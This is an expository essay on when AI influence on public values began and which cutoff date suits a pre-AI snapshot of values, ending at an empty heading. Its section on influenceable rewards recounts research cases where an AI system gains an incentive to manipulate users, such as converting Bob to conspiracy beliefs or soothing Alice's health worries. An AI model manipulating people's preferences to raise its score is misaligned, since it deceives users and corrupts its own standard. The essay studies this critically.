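# When AI Influence on Public Values Began: Comparing the Candidate Cutoff Dates

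## The question and the candidate dates

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act according to what people prefer, value or intend. Designers must decide whose values to use, and from what time, because values change. Some people propose using the values that the general public held before AI systems began to shape them. A system cannot alter the past, so a record of those values gives designers a standard that the system cannot influence.

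The proposal needs a date, and at least five are plausible, spread over 25 years. The earliest is late 1997, when free machine translation appeared on the web. The latest is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

### Aligning a system with public values

A system's alignment target is the standard its designers want it to meet. The target might be one user's wishes, a company's rulebook, or the values of a whole public. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe the usual procedure, in which researchers infer people's preferences from behaviour or feedback, then optimise the system to satisfy them.

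Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security, achievement and benevolence, which last the longest. Someone who values health may still want fast food tonight. Public values are the values of a population as a whole, including how it ranks them when they conflict.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, describes one way to consult the public about how AI models should behave. The company sets out how its own models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. Researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed them prompts for which the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. Each participant ranked four possible answers to a prompt and explained the ranking. A separate AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it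 about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and the company adopted some proposals and put others aside.

OpenAI lists several limits, including the small sample and the requirement that participants read English. The method also does not capture how principles shift over time, which matters directly for the choice of date. OpenAI published the results nearly three years after it released ChatGPT, and it had recruited participants with differing levels of AI use. Their rankings are evidence of what they valued by then, after any influence AI systems had already had on their values.

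### When the system can move the standard

An AI system aligned with public values may change its own target, because it may affect the people whose values set it. A thermostat, by contrast, works because heating the room does not turn the dial.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, it may score higher by soothing her worries about health than by encouraging her to keep to the plan. Alice then ends up eating badly and feeling content. The assistant has done well by her final preferences, but the result might have horrified her when she made the request.

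In their second example, a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. Suppose the system's objective is to maximise a total in which each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob objects to it. Once converted, he likes the material, so each further exposure scores +100. From the third step onward, the total is positive (−100 + 100 + 100 = +100), and converting Bob serves the objective better than leaving him alone. The system can therefore have a reason to manipulate him even if nobody programmed it to do so.

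According to Carroll and colleagues, ranking systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. The example is a toy whose designers chose its values to make the point, so it shows that the incentive can exist but not how often real systems act on it.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how this process can form a loop across a whole population. AI systems learn values from human data, influence people's opinions in conversation, and then learn again from the opinions they have influenced. A developer who measures public values after a few turns of the loop will find people and systems in closer agreement. That agreement might equally mean that the systems have learned what people value or that people have moved towards the systems. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that if the only test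 is whether people's expressed preferences are met, a system that respects those preferences can score the same as one that reshaped them.

### The case for a snapshot

A snapshot is a record of what the public valued at one time, taken from surveys, texts or both. The World Values Survey, a large international series of questionnaires, can supply one. It covers topics such as democracy, equality, immigration, religion and trust. The study "Which Humans?" has already put the survey's questions to an AI model and treated the model as one more country in the data, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK.

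The argument for taking the snapshot from before AI runs as follows.

1. To align a system with public values, designers need evidence of what those values are.
2. AI systems can change public values. Evidence gathered after they have done so mixes what people valued independently with what the systems led them to value.
3. Evidence gathered before the influence began cannot contain its effects.
4. Designers should therefore use a snapshot from before that time, which means that they need a date.

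Bob's case supports the third step. It also shows why the fourth matters, because a fixed standard protects people from influence only if someone recorded it early enough. If the system scores everything by the preferences Bob had before any exposure, it does best by leaving him alone. But if designers first measure his preferences after he has become a believer, the same rule leads the system to keep him one, and to convert him again if he stops believing. Measuring again later may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he may simply repeat that he likes being one.

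The four steps rest on an unstated premise that AI's influence on values should be treated differently from other influences. Schools, churches, advertising and television all shape values, and nobody suggests removing their effects from the record. Kanwal and Tran go further and treat preferences as something people construct through dealings with tools, institutions and one another, which leaves no untouched set of values to recover. The best reason to single out AI is probably the circularity. Designers would use public values to decide how an AI system should behave, which they do not do for a church, so the system would have influenced the standard used to judge it. This argument requires only that pre-AI values be independent of the system being judged, not that they be purer or wiser than later ones.

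### The risk of freezing values

The main objection is that old values become outdated. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user named Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A system that keeps serving those preferences may encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them by himself. A fixed standard also doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant that serves his preferences encourages him to become one. Living as a poet makes him hate it, so the assistant has changed his preferences by satisfying his original ones.

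For populations, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put the objection into a mathematical model. Each simulated person has a set of values, V, and a personal AI assistant that keeps its own estimate of them, M. The assistant updates the estimate at each step by the rule

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

where λ is the speed at which it learns. If λ is high, M follows the person closely. If λ is low, M lags behind and describes the person as he or she used to be. The assistant meanwhile moves the person's values by α(M − V), a pull towards its own estimate whose strength is α. Other forces act on V as well: the average values of the person's neighbours, small random changes, and experience of a social environment in which some values work better than others. That environment drifts, and now and then it jumps.

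In this model, an assistant that updates slowly pulls people back towards their past values. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment of fixed strength can delay people's adaptation to new conditions and leave whole groups with values that no longer suit them, which they call value lock-in. The model can also produce what they call a trust trap. People use an assistant more when its estimate agrees with their values, so they can keep using it heavily after both the estimate and their values have stopped fitting the world around them. A permanent snapshot would be the extreme case, in which λ is zero and M never changes.

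The model assumes that everyone has a personal assistant, and that at any time some set of values best fits social conditions, so values can fall behind as conditions change. The second assumption may suit norms of coordination better than moral convictions, and Tomašev and colleagues disclaim any ethical prescription, since resisting what society rewards is sometimes a duty. Still, the direction of the result is hard to dispute. Surveys find that values differ between generations, and a system that held everyone to one year's answers would work against changes that people had good reason to make.

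The objection is stronger against using a snapshot as a permanent target than against using one as a point of comparison. Designers could compare later values with the snapshot to see what has changed, then ask whether people changed for reasons they would accept. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Carroll and colleagues also consider scoring a system by the preferences people would have developed without it, which allows for natural change. Estimating those preferences requires a starting point from before the influence, so this approach also needs a date.

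### Onset and cutoff

Two different things go by the name of "the date when AI influence began", and they call for different kinds of argument.

The onset is the time when AI began to influence public values. It may span years, differ between countries, and never be known exactly, but it does not depend on what anyone decides.

The cutoff is the date after which someone chooses to exclude evidence about public values. A cutoff later than the onset of AI influence lets in evidence that AI has already affected, while one much earlier throws away good evidence and leaves an older picture of the public. Someone who worries more about the first mistake could reasonably choose a cutoff well before the most likely onset, so a good cutoff need not be a good estimate of the onset. Whether every cutoff is arbitrary is a separate question, and it is more about this choice than about when the influence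 began.

*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, uses 2022 as the cutoff between text that is almost certainly human and text that may include machine writing. It compares the older text to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions. The paper is about the supply of clean data for training AI models. A person can write a text without AI after AI has influenced their values, so a cutoff for human authorship may not work as a cutoff for AI influence on values.

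The choice of cutoff affects how much of a survey counts as pre-AI evidence. "Which Humans?" uses a round of the World Values Survey with data from mid-2017 to early 2022. A cutoff at the release of ChatGPT would include the whole round, one in 2020 would split it, and one in 1997 would exclude all of it.

### The five candidates

Several of the candidate dates involve a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It can finish a sentence or write an essay by making these predictions repeatedly.

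| Candidate date | Technology | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1997 | Free online machine translation | Turns text from one human language into another, for anyone with a web browser |
| 2010s | Feeds ranked for engagement | Select and order the posts or videos each user sees, in order to increase engagement: clicks, viewing time, replies and similar behaviour |
| 2015 and 2018 | Smart Reply and Smart Compose | Features of Google's email services: Smart Reply (2015) offers short ready-made answers to a message, and Smart Compose (2018) suggests how to finish a sentence while the user types |
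| 2020 | GPT-3 | A large language model from OpenAI that writes many kinds of text in response to a short written instruction or example |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A chatbot from OpenAI that puts a language model behind a conversation, so that anyone can question it in ordinary language |

Machine translation and the email features produce text, as GPT-3 and ChatGPT do, though in very different amounts. A ranked feed determines who sees what other people have written or filmed, without adding any text.

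The dates also differ in precision. ChatGPT's release can be dated to the day, and *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (2026), which describes a research project on the subject, treats that day as the point from which society began to gain experience of the issue. Ranked feeds can be dated only to a decade, because platforms adopted them at different times and kept changing them. Smart Reply and Smart Compose came out three years apart, so a cutoff based on these email features could fall in either year.

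Each of these is the date a technology became available. For any of them to mark the start of AI influence on public values, the technology must also have changed what people value.

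## What counts as AI influence on public values

The date at which AI influence began depends partly on how "AI" and "values" are defined, so people who agree on all the facts can still give different dates. Someone who counts the ranking of a news feed as AI, and opinions about immigration as values, will find influence years earlier than someone who means chatbots and lasting moral priorities.

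### Two senses of "AI"

Governments have had to define AI to regulate it. In November 2023 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, approved a revised definition, which the OECD (2024) explained in a memorandum the following March. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines AI systems in almost the same words.

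Both definitions depend on the word "infers". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that a system infers if it learns from data or reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded. A program that only carries out fixed rules written by people does not infer. A spam filter trained on hand-labelled emails therefore counts as AI, as does an early expert system for medical diagnosis. An ordinary spreadsheet does not, nor does a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula.

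In everyday use, "AI" often means something narrower, a machine that writes or talks. People have often used "generative AI" and "AI" interchangeably, as Tech Brew (2025) noted. In late 2024, the polling company Gallup surveyed about 4,000 American adults, using a wide definition that counted navigation apps, virtual assistants and social media feeds as products with AI features. Nearly everyone used such products, but 64% did not realise they were using AI (Maese, *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*).

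Not everyone uses the narrow sense, though. Brookings, an American research institute, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 57% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but 33% had ever used a chatbot. So at least 24% of adults must have had something other than a chatbot in mind.

A wide definition of AI allows a much earlier onset than a narrow one. If AI means a machine that writes at length, the candidates are GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the onset is 2020 at the earliest. A definition that covers any system that infers recommendations or content also includes Smart Reply, Smart Compose and the feeds of the 2010s that were ordered by a learned model. Machine translation could move the date back to 1997, but the European Commission's guidelines support either answer on whether a translator built from hand-written grammar is AI. They include language processing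 based on grammar and logic but exclude systems based on rules defined only by people.

Legislators wrote these definitions to decide which products to regulate, and the definitions can be awkward to use for dating a social change. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a program that speeds up mathematical optimisation does only "basic data processing", which puts it outside the definition. By that reasoning, a system could count as AI when it was new and stop counting after years of use, even if its effect on people stayed the same.

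A better way to choose between the narrow and wide senses is to consider the snapshot's purpose, which is to keep a system from influencing the standard used to align it. If designers will use the snapshot only for chatbots, the narrow sense is enough, because feeds are then an outside influence, like television. Designers need the wide sense if they also want to align feeds.

### Curation and generation

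The legal definitions list recommendations and content together, but these outputs influence people's values in different ways. Curation is choosing and ordering what people see, while generation is producing the words or images themselves.

A curating system works by choosing what people see. It might put ten of a thousand available posts at the top of a person's screen. Kanwal and Tran argue that preferences spread on such platforms less by direct persuasion than by patterns in who encounters what. They cite an experiment in which researchers placed automated agents in a network of people. The agents only encouraged cooperation between particular pairs, and cooperation rose across the network. The experiment measured behaviour, not values, but it shows that a system can affect a group without presenting arguments to it.

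A recommendation feed is AI in the wide sense when a model learns from users' behaviour what to show them next. A feed that shows posts in order of date is not AI even in that sense, because it follows a fixed rule.

An AI system that writes text adds to what people read, and it can put forward a view that nobody in the conversation holds. It also leaves machine-made text behind. This text contamination can occur without any influence on values, as when a program fills a shop's website with product descriptions. A ranked feed could change what millions of people care about without generating any text.

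### Values, opinions, preferences and wording

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), a chapter written for the European Social Survey, summarizes psychologists' usual definition of values. Values are beliefs, tied to emotion, about which goals are worth pursuing. They apply across situations, so someone who values honesty values it at work, in sport and among friends. People use values to judge actions and policies, and rank them by importance. The ranking matters most when values conflict. For example, going to church may serve tradition and conformity at the expense of pleasure and independence.

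An opinion, or attitude, concerns a particular object, such as a law or a politician. People can hold the same opinion because of different values. Schwartz gives the example of people who choose "protecting freedom of speech" as their country's most important goal. Most of them presumably value openness and tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group might choose it out of fear of government control.

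Opinions also move with circumstances. One widely used set of survey questions sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by the goals they choose for their country. Schwartz reports that replacing the goal of "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changes the result, producing more materialists when unemployment is high and fewer when inflation is high. A person can therefore change categories without changing values. Likewise, an AI system that changes what people think about a tax or a border policy may not have changed their values.

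Passing preferences differ from values mainly in how long they last. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reviews the evidence on how values change. Priming, in which an experimenter brings an idea to mind without the participant noticing, can briefly make a value seem more important. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Finnish students placed more importance on security and tradition and less on openness to change, but only briefly. In one experiment, participants who had worked through their own reasons for helping others still valued helping more up to a month later. No agreed duration separates a preference from a value, so anyone who claims that an AI system changed values should say how long the change lasted.

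Choice of words is the weakest evidence of the four. People can pick up an adjective from a chatbot as easily as from a colleague, and studies that count such words measure an effect on language. Word counts can also help researchers study values, but only if the words express values. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield, whose work Steinert describes, used the frequency of words in Google's collection of scanned books to study how values changed between 1800 and 2000. The spread of a new synonym for "examine" doesn't show what the people using it care about.

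Steinert reports that values tend to change together. When security becomes more important to people, compatible values such as tradition usually do too, and values with opposing goals become less important. Researchers could look for this pattern in surveys to help tell whether an AI system has changed people's values or only their vocabulary, since a change in vocabulary alone should not produce it.

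### How alignment research uses the word

Research on AI alignment seldom draws these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and only 9% based values on principles. In addition, 91% did not specify which people's values the system should follow.

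Researchers often treat preferences as values, largely because they mostly record which of two answers people, or increasingly another AI model, prefer. Smart and colleagues quote an exception, a paper in which OpenAI researchers acknowledged that their training had fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their hired labellers and themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the main philosophical objection to treating preferences as values, which is that preferences miss much of what value words mean and that people may have values they cannot weigh on a common scale.

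The percentages are uncertain. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited four influential works on training models from human feedback or on making them helpful and harmless, so their sample probably overrepresents researchers who work with preferences. At least two readers judged each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values. That is 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

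The review's finding that 53% of the papers treated values as static is weaker still, because the readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time, or 0.13 on the same scale. The 53% figure would be the most relevant one here if it were reliable, since anyone who assumes that values never change has no reason to ask when to measure them.

### "Public" and "influence"

It makes sense to ask about the values of a whole public. *Values* (2015), an overview of the psychology, notes that researchers can study the values of groups and societies, though they rarely study attitudes that way. But members of a public rank values differently, and Steinert cites research that found more variation in values among individuals within a society than between societies. An average can therefore hide an influence. If a system made half the population more attached to tradition and the other half less, the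 average could stay the same while the public divided.

AI influence on public values is the difference between what people value and what they would have valued without the AI system. Values were changing before any of the candidate technologies existed, so a change that follows a product's release may have another cause. Influence can also keep values the same when they would otherwise have shifted, as in the model by Tomašev and colleagues.

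### Four meanings of "onset"

People who say that AI influence "began" in a certain year may mean any of four different events. To tell these apart, suppose a company releases an app called Nestor, which answers parents' questions about raising children. Its answers tend to favour letting children decide things for themselves.

| Meaning of "onset" | What has to happen | Date for Nestor |
|---|---|---|
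| The system is available | People can use it | January 2010: the company releases the app |
| It leaves a trace | It makes a measurable mark on writing or speech | 2011: one of its stock phrases, "let the child lead", spreads through parents' online forums |
| It has reach | Much of the public comes into contact with it, and often | 2013: half the country's parents use it every month |
| It changes attitudes | People judge or rank things differently because of it | 2016: parents rank independence further above obedience than before, with no such change in a similar neighbouring country that never had the app |

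A survey from 2012 would count as free of AI influence if the onset is the change in attitudes, but as contaminated if the onset is availability. The order of the dates can also vary. In this example, Nestor leaves a trace before it reaches many people because its first users happen to be the parents who post most on forums. A system that people consult in private might reach millions without leaving any trace.

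Only the change in attitudes shows when an influence on values began, and only if the change is deep enough. If parents had just become more relaxed about bedtimes, 2016 would mark a change in opinion rather than a change in values. A system cannot influence anyone before people can use it, so its release date is the earliest its influence could have begun and the most cautious cutoff.

The date when attitudes changed is also the hardest to find. If researchers surveyed Nestor's country only in 2009 and 2016, the shift could have come at any point after the release, or not at all. Steinert describes a study which found that young people in Turkey became more individualistic and competitive between 1989 and 1995, a fast change for a generation. Yet researchers found that the fall of communist governments in Central and Eastern Europe had no significant effect on people's values five or six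 years later. If such a large political upheaval can leave values unchanged, the release of a popular product is weak evidence that the product changed them.

### The argument that every candidate needs

Anyone who proposes one of the five dates as the onset has to defend the same argument:

(a) The system is AI in the relevant sense.

(b) It had reached much of the public by that date.

(c) Contact with it changes people's values, and not only their wording.

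(d) Nothing earlier meets conditions (a) to (c).

If all four hold, AI influence on public values began at about that date.

At most one of the candidate dates can be right, because no AI influence on public values can have come before the start date. A supporter of ChatGPT's release date has to rule out every older technology, but needs only one good reason against each. For example, ranked feeds, which some people describe as the public's first contact with AI, are ruled out if AI means a machine that writes, or if the feeds turn out not to change values. A wide definition of AI therefore helps the early candidates in two ways, by making them eligible and by giving supporters of later dates more technologies to rule out.

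An AI system's effect on average public values depends on both how many people use it and how much it changes them. Suppose using a system raises the importance people give to a value by 0.3 points on a six-point scale, and has no effect on anyone else. If 10% of the public use it, the national average rises by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 points. If half the public use it, the average rises by 0.15 points. Assume answers have a standard deviation of one point, and researchers survey 1,000 people before and a different 1,000 after. Chance alone will often produce differences of up to about 0.09 points, so the researchers would probably detect the larger rise and miss the smaller one. AI influence could therefore begin years before researchers could detect it with a survey of ordinary size.

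The argument also assumes that one system meets all the conditions by itself. Translation, suggested replies and feeds might each have had a slight effect, and together produced a real change before any one of them met all the conditions. In that case, naming a single product as the start would be misleading.

### Hard cases

A spelling checker that compares each word with a stored list is basic data processing under the Commission's guidelines, but one that has learned from millions of sentences which word fits the context is an AI system, though its user may see the same red underline. The difference hardly matters for values, because correcting "recieve" changes nobody's priorities, and both checkers fail condition (c). A checker that suggested "chair" whenever someone typed "chairman" would be a closer call, since that choice of word involves a judgement about fairness.

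A translation program can pass on someone else's views. A reader who follows a foreign newspaper in machine translation for years may come to share its outlook on religion. If she would not have read the paper without the program, then the program influenced her values by the counterfactual test. But she would have changed in the same way if a human translator had produced the same sentences.

How much influence an AI translation program has depends on what it is compared with. Its influence is large compared with no translation at all, but compared with a faithful human translation, it is limited to whatever the program distorts, for instance by making polite disagreement sound blunt. The comparison with a human translator fits the purpose of a snapshot better because it isolates what the program itself contributed. For AI-ranked feeds, the useful comparison is probably with a feed in date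 order, since reading other people's posts can change a person's mind even without AI ranking.

Finally, AI can influence people who never use it, through what its users write. A grandfather in Nestor's country has never opened the app, but he reads the forums where parents repeat its advice, and by 2016 he too thinks children should decide more for themselves. His values would not have changed without the app, so he counts as influenced. Kanwal and Tran point to a long line of social research on how beliefs and desires spread by imitation, which makes his case ordinary.

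His case also shows why the app's effect is hard to measure. A study that compared Nestor's users with non-users in the same country would count him as unaffected, and would understate the effect because both groups' values had changed. The neighbouring country that never had the app is a better comparison.

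## The comparison with low-background steel

People who want to preserve pre-AI writing often compare it to low-background steel, which steelmakers produced before the first nuclear explosions. This comparison makes choosing a cutoff look easy, because it only requires finding the date of the explosion and keeping whatever is older. That works fairly well for text but much less well for values, because someone can write every word of a text unaided and still hold views that an AI system shaped.

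### Why physicists wanted old steel

Steelmaking uses large amounts of gas from the atmosphere. In the Bessemer process, the standard method for about a century from 1856, workers blew air through molten iron. Many steelworks later switched to pure oxygen, which also comes from the atmosphere. With either method, particles in the air can end up in the metal.

After the United States detonated the first atomic bomb in July 1945, governments carried out hundreds of nuclear tests above ground, as Quartz's *The search for a clean slate* recounts. The explosions released radionuclides, unstable atoms that give off radiation as they break down, into the air, and some of these, such as cobalt-60, got into new steel. The amounts were too small to harm people, but a Geiger counter cannot measure faint radiation accurately if its own metal is radioactive, so makers of sensitive instruments looked for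 steel made before 1945. Builders at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, used only steel from before the Second World War for a room where staff measured radioactivity in people's bodies. Some older steel came from about 50 warships that the German navy scuttled at Scapa Flow, in Scotland, after the First World War.

At its peak, fallout from nuclear tests added 0.11 millisieverts a year to the average person's radiation dose, less than 5% of the 2.40 that comes from natural sources. This added dose began to decline in 1963, when a treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and was only 0.005 by 2008. New steel is now clean enough for most purposes. A few very sensitive instruments still need low-background steel, and some need even less radioactive materials, such as high-purity copper.

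Even for steel, 1945 is a simplified cutoff. The first nuclear explosion has an exact date, but fallout built up over almost two decades, so a furnace in 1946 took in much cleaner air than one in 1962.

### From steel to text

People began comparing text to low-background steel almost as soon as ChatGPT was released. In December 2022, users of an online technology forum asked whether AI had ended the internet's "low background radiation" era. They had some reason to ask. Six days after the chatbot's release, Willison (2022) quoted an announcement from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. People had posted thousands of ChatGPT's answers, which looked plausible but were often wrong, and the volunteers who checked the site could not keep up. The start of text contamination on that site can therefore be dated to within a week, which is possible for few other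 parts of the web.

In March 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming set up a website called Low-background Steel, which lists sources of text, images and video from before what he calls the explosion of AI-generated content in 2022. According to Graham-Cumming's *Low-background Steel* (2025), the list includes a copy of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT's release, the Arctic Code Vault (a store of software on Svalbard) and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* treats the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, as the same kind of source.

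These collections are equally good as sources of human writing, but not as snapshots of public values. Many Project Gutenberg authors died generations ago, so their books provide little evidence of what the public valued in 2021. The Arctic Code Vault provides even less because it holds computer code.

The clearest case of a researcher giving up on new text is Robyn Speer, who announced in 2024 that she would no longer update wordfreq, her program that recorded how often people use words. It covered more than 40 languages and drew on Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit, according to Language Hat's *wordfreq shuts down*. Speer wrote that generative AI had polluted the data and that she doubted anyone had reliable information about how humans had used language after 2021. In her view, the web was now full of text that nobody had written to communicate anything, and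 counting it would distort the frequencies.

The headline of 404 Media's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* gives pollution as the only reason for the shutdown, but Speer had others. She explains in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that people now assume, usually correctly, that anyone collecting large amounts of text is training an AI model. She did not want to work on anything that could be confused with generative AI or could benefit it, so she might have stopped even if the data had been cleaner than she feared. Her judgement about pollution carries weight because she had worked closely with this kind of data, but it does not measure how much of the web machines had written.

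If she is right, researchers have also lost a way to study values. Patricia Greenfield's work on two centuries of books depended on word frequencies reflecting what people chose to write about. A similar study of the web since 2022 would partly measure what language models tend to write about.

### Model collapse

People who want to preserve old text mostly want it for training AI models. Their main worry is model collapse, in which models that learn repeatedly from the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Burden and colleagues compare this to photocopying a photocopy.

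Suppose 1% of people wear red hats and 99% wear blue ones, and a model learns from a random sample of 20 people. The chance that all 20 wear blue is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%. A model trained on such a sample produces only blue hats. If mixing its output with human text reduces red hats to 0.5% of the total, the chance that the next sample misses them rises to about 90%. After enough rounds, red hats disappear, and developers may not notice because the decline is gradual.

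This example overstates the risk in practice because its sample is so small. With 2,000 people instead of 20, the chance of missing every red hat in the first round is about two in a billion. Anything rare relative to the sample size, such as an unusual dialect or a minority religion, is still at risk.

The usual reply to the prediction of collapse is that developers can keep their old data. Full collapse requires each model to learn mainly from the output of the one before. If developers add new text to a collection that still holds the original human text, the original becomes a smaller share of the collection but never disappears, and developers can give it more weight. This reply weakens the prediction, but it depends on someone having kept the older material.

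Burden and colleagues acknowledge the efforts to prevent collapse and say only that these might not be enough in the long run. One of them, Maurice Chiodo, says in an interview quoted in Landymore's *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet* that it is unclear how much of a problem collapse will be. If it is one, he says, cleaning the data afterwards would be extremely expensive and probably impossible. His case for saving old text as a precaution therefore doesn't depend on collapse being likely.

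Anyone who infers public values from text faces a related problem even if no model ever collapses. If models mostly repeat common views and their output fills the web, a researcher who samples the web may conclude that a minority view has disappeared even though the people who hold it have not changed their minds.

### The legal argument for sharing old data

Burden and colleagues worry mainly about competition. Companies that collected data before 2022 have training sets that are almost certainly free of machine-written text, and a company founded later cannot go back and collect its own. The established companies also produce much of the contamination, roughly in proportion to their success. If clean data turns out to be essential, newcomers may be unable to compete no matter how much money they raise.

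European competition law offers one weak remedy. A newcomer would have to show that the company holding the data dominates its market, abused this position by refusing access, and had no good justification for refusing. Such cases take years, and the company can cite copyright, trade secrets or its users' privacy. Germany added a specific rule on data access in 2021, but it has had little visible effect, perhaps because young AI companies cannot afford long lawsuits against the firms they depend on.

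Burden and colleagues therefore propose new arrangements, including a legal duty to share large uncontaminated datasets for reasonable payment. They also suggest a "data trustee", a body that would store the remaining pre-2022 data and add any later data it could verify. An international fund could collect a fee each time someone trained a model on the data, much as treaties on genetic resources share the profits from plants and seeds.

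Unlike a sunken warship, which is harmless, a single store of private messages is a target for hackers, who could leak its contents or deliberately contaminate them. A trustee would also have to remain honest and well funded for decades.

A trustee could also help people who want a snapshot, because private messages show what people cared about when they were not answering a questionnaire. But people wrote those messages for one another, so using them to set the standard for an AI system would need a stronger justification than using a survey whose respondents agreed to take part.

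### Proving that a text is old

Chiodo describes data from before 2022 as clean and all later data as dirty. In their joint article, he and his colleagues are less strict, saying that later data is more contaminated but that data from 2024 may still be clean enough for training. They also say that date stamps are easy to change, which matters because an archive is only useful if people can trust its dates.

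Publication dates in ordinary search tools can be unreliable. Members of one technology forum found that a Google search for pages published between 2010 and 2020 returned pages from ChatGPT's website, which did not exist then. Google appeared to be guessing the dates from the content of the pages. A researcher who used that filter to build a pre-AI collection could include text from ChatGPT by mistake.

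One solution is to record a file's date verifiably when saving it. Edwards (2020), in *Fake video threatens to rewrite history. Here’s how to protect it*, proposed this for a different reason, fearing that forgers would use AI to invent historical recordings, together with fake news reports to support them. He suggested calculating a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and publishing it with the date in a shared ledger that nobody can rewrite. If someone recalculates the hash years later and it matches, this proves that the file existed by that date, but not that its contents are true.

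In October 2020, Edwards wrote that he wanted the whole of 20th-century media recorded in this way by a date in the near future, "say, January 1, 2022". He meant the date as an example of a deadline for finishing an archive, and he could not have been reporting when contamination began, although the date is 11 months before ChatGPT's release and close to the point after which Speer stopped trusting her data.

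The method works less well for material that already exists. A commenter on *Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether the project would record when each item was created or only when the project processed it. Finding the creation date is the difficult part, because a hash made in 2026 cannot show whether a text comes from 2021 or 2025. If the project recorded only its own processing dates, a huge amount of older material would appear to come from the same few months, and careless users might mistake these for creation dates.

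Survey data is easier to date than text from the web, because survey organisations record when they conducted each interview and publish their data in numbered rounds. That is a considerable advantage for a snapshot.

### Clean text and uninfluenced authors

To support a cutoff for values, the comparison with steel needs a further argument:

(a) Before some date, people wrote without AI.

(b) Text from before that date has not changed since.

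(c) Text that people wrote without AI shows what they valued without AI's influence.

Therefore, text from before that date shows what people valued without AI's influence.

The claim that people wrote without AI is roughly true of the years before 2022. One exception is machine translation, which Google researchers warned as early as 2011 was getting into the web text they used for training. The claim that old text stays the same is true if someone has kept an unaltered copy. Claim (c) has a more serious problem.

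Suppose a woman named Marta writes to her local newspaper in 2019 to argue that the town should put safety before hospitality to strangers. She writes the letter without help from any program, but for five years she has followed the news through a feed ranked for engagement. If the feed had been in date order, she would still have put hospitality first. Her letter is clean text, but it records a value that an AI system, in the wide sense, helped to produce.

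| | AI has not influenced the author's values | AI has influenced the author's values |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the text | A letter from 1985 | Marta's letter |
| A machine wrote the text | A letter that a chatbot drafts in 2024 for a man who already held the view and checks every line | A letter that a chatbot drafts in 2024 for a man whom it has just persuaded |

An archive of pre-AI text separates the two rows of this table, but a snapshot of pre-AI values has to separate the columns. The rows and columns would match only if writing for people were the only way AI could influence them. Whether feeds changed many people as they changed Marta is an empirical question, and we can't answer it from an archive of letters because her letter looks the same either way.

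Survey answers can reflect AI influence without containing any machine-written text. If a person ticks a box in 2026 to say that tradition is very important to her, a chatbot may have strongly influenced her answer. The date when machine-written text became widespread online is therefore irrelevant to survey evidence.

The same data can be clean by one standard and suspect by the other. Burden and colleagues treat human feedback, such as users' ratings of a chatbot's answers, as an essential input for AI, like old text. Companies want this feedback because it comes from people. But everyone who gives it is using an AI system at the time, so it is some of the worst evidence available of what people value without AI.

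In some in-between cases, a person writes every word but a machine has affected what is worth writing or how to say it. Long before ChatGPT, companies filled the web with pages meant to rank highly in search results. A person may have written such a page, but it mainly shows what the search engine rewarded. One participant in a forum debate argues that AI text has mostly replaced these pages. In a forum discussion of *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, another participant predicts that chatbots' style will spread into human writing as students learn to start from a machine's first draft. They call human and machine text completely "miscible", with text from before 2022 as the only baseline, "like pre-atomic steel". The prediction is about wording, which is weak evidence of values, but it gives a reason to doubt that checking who wrote a text will be enough to protect even studies of language.

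### Old steel can be tested, but old values cannot

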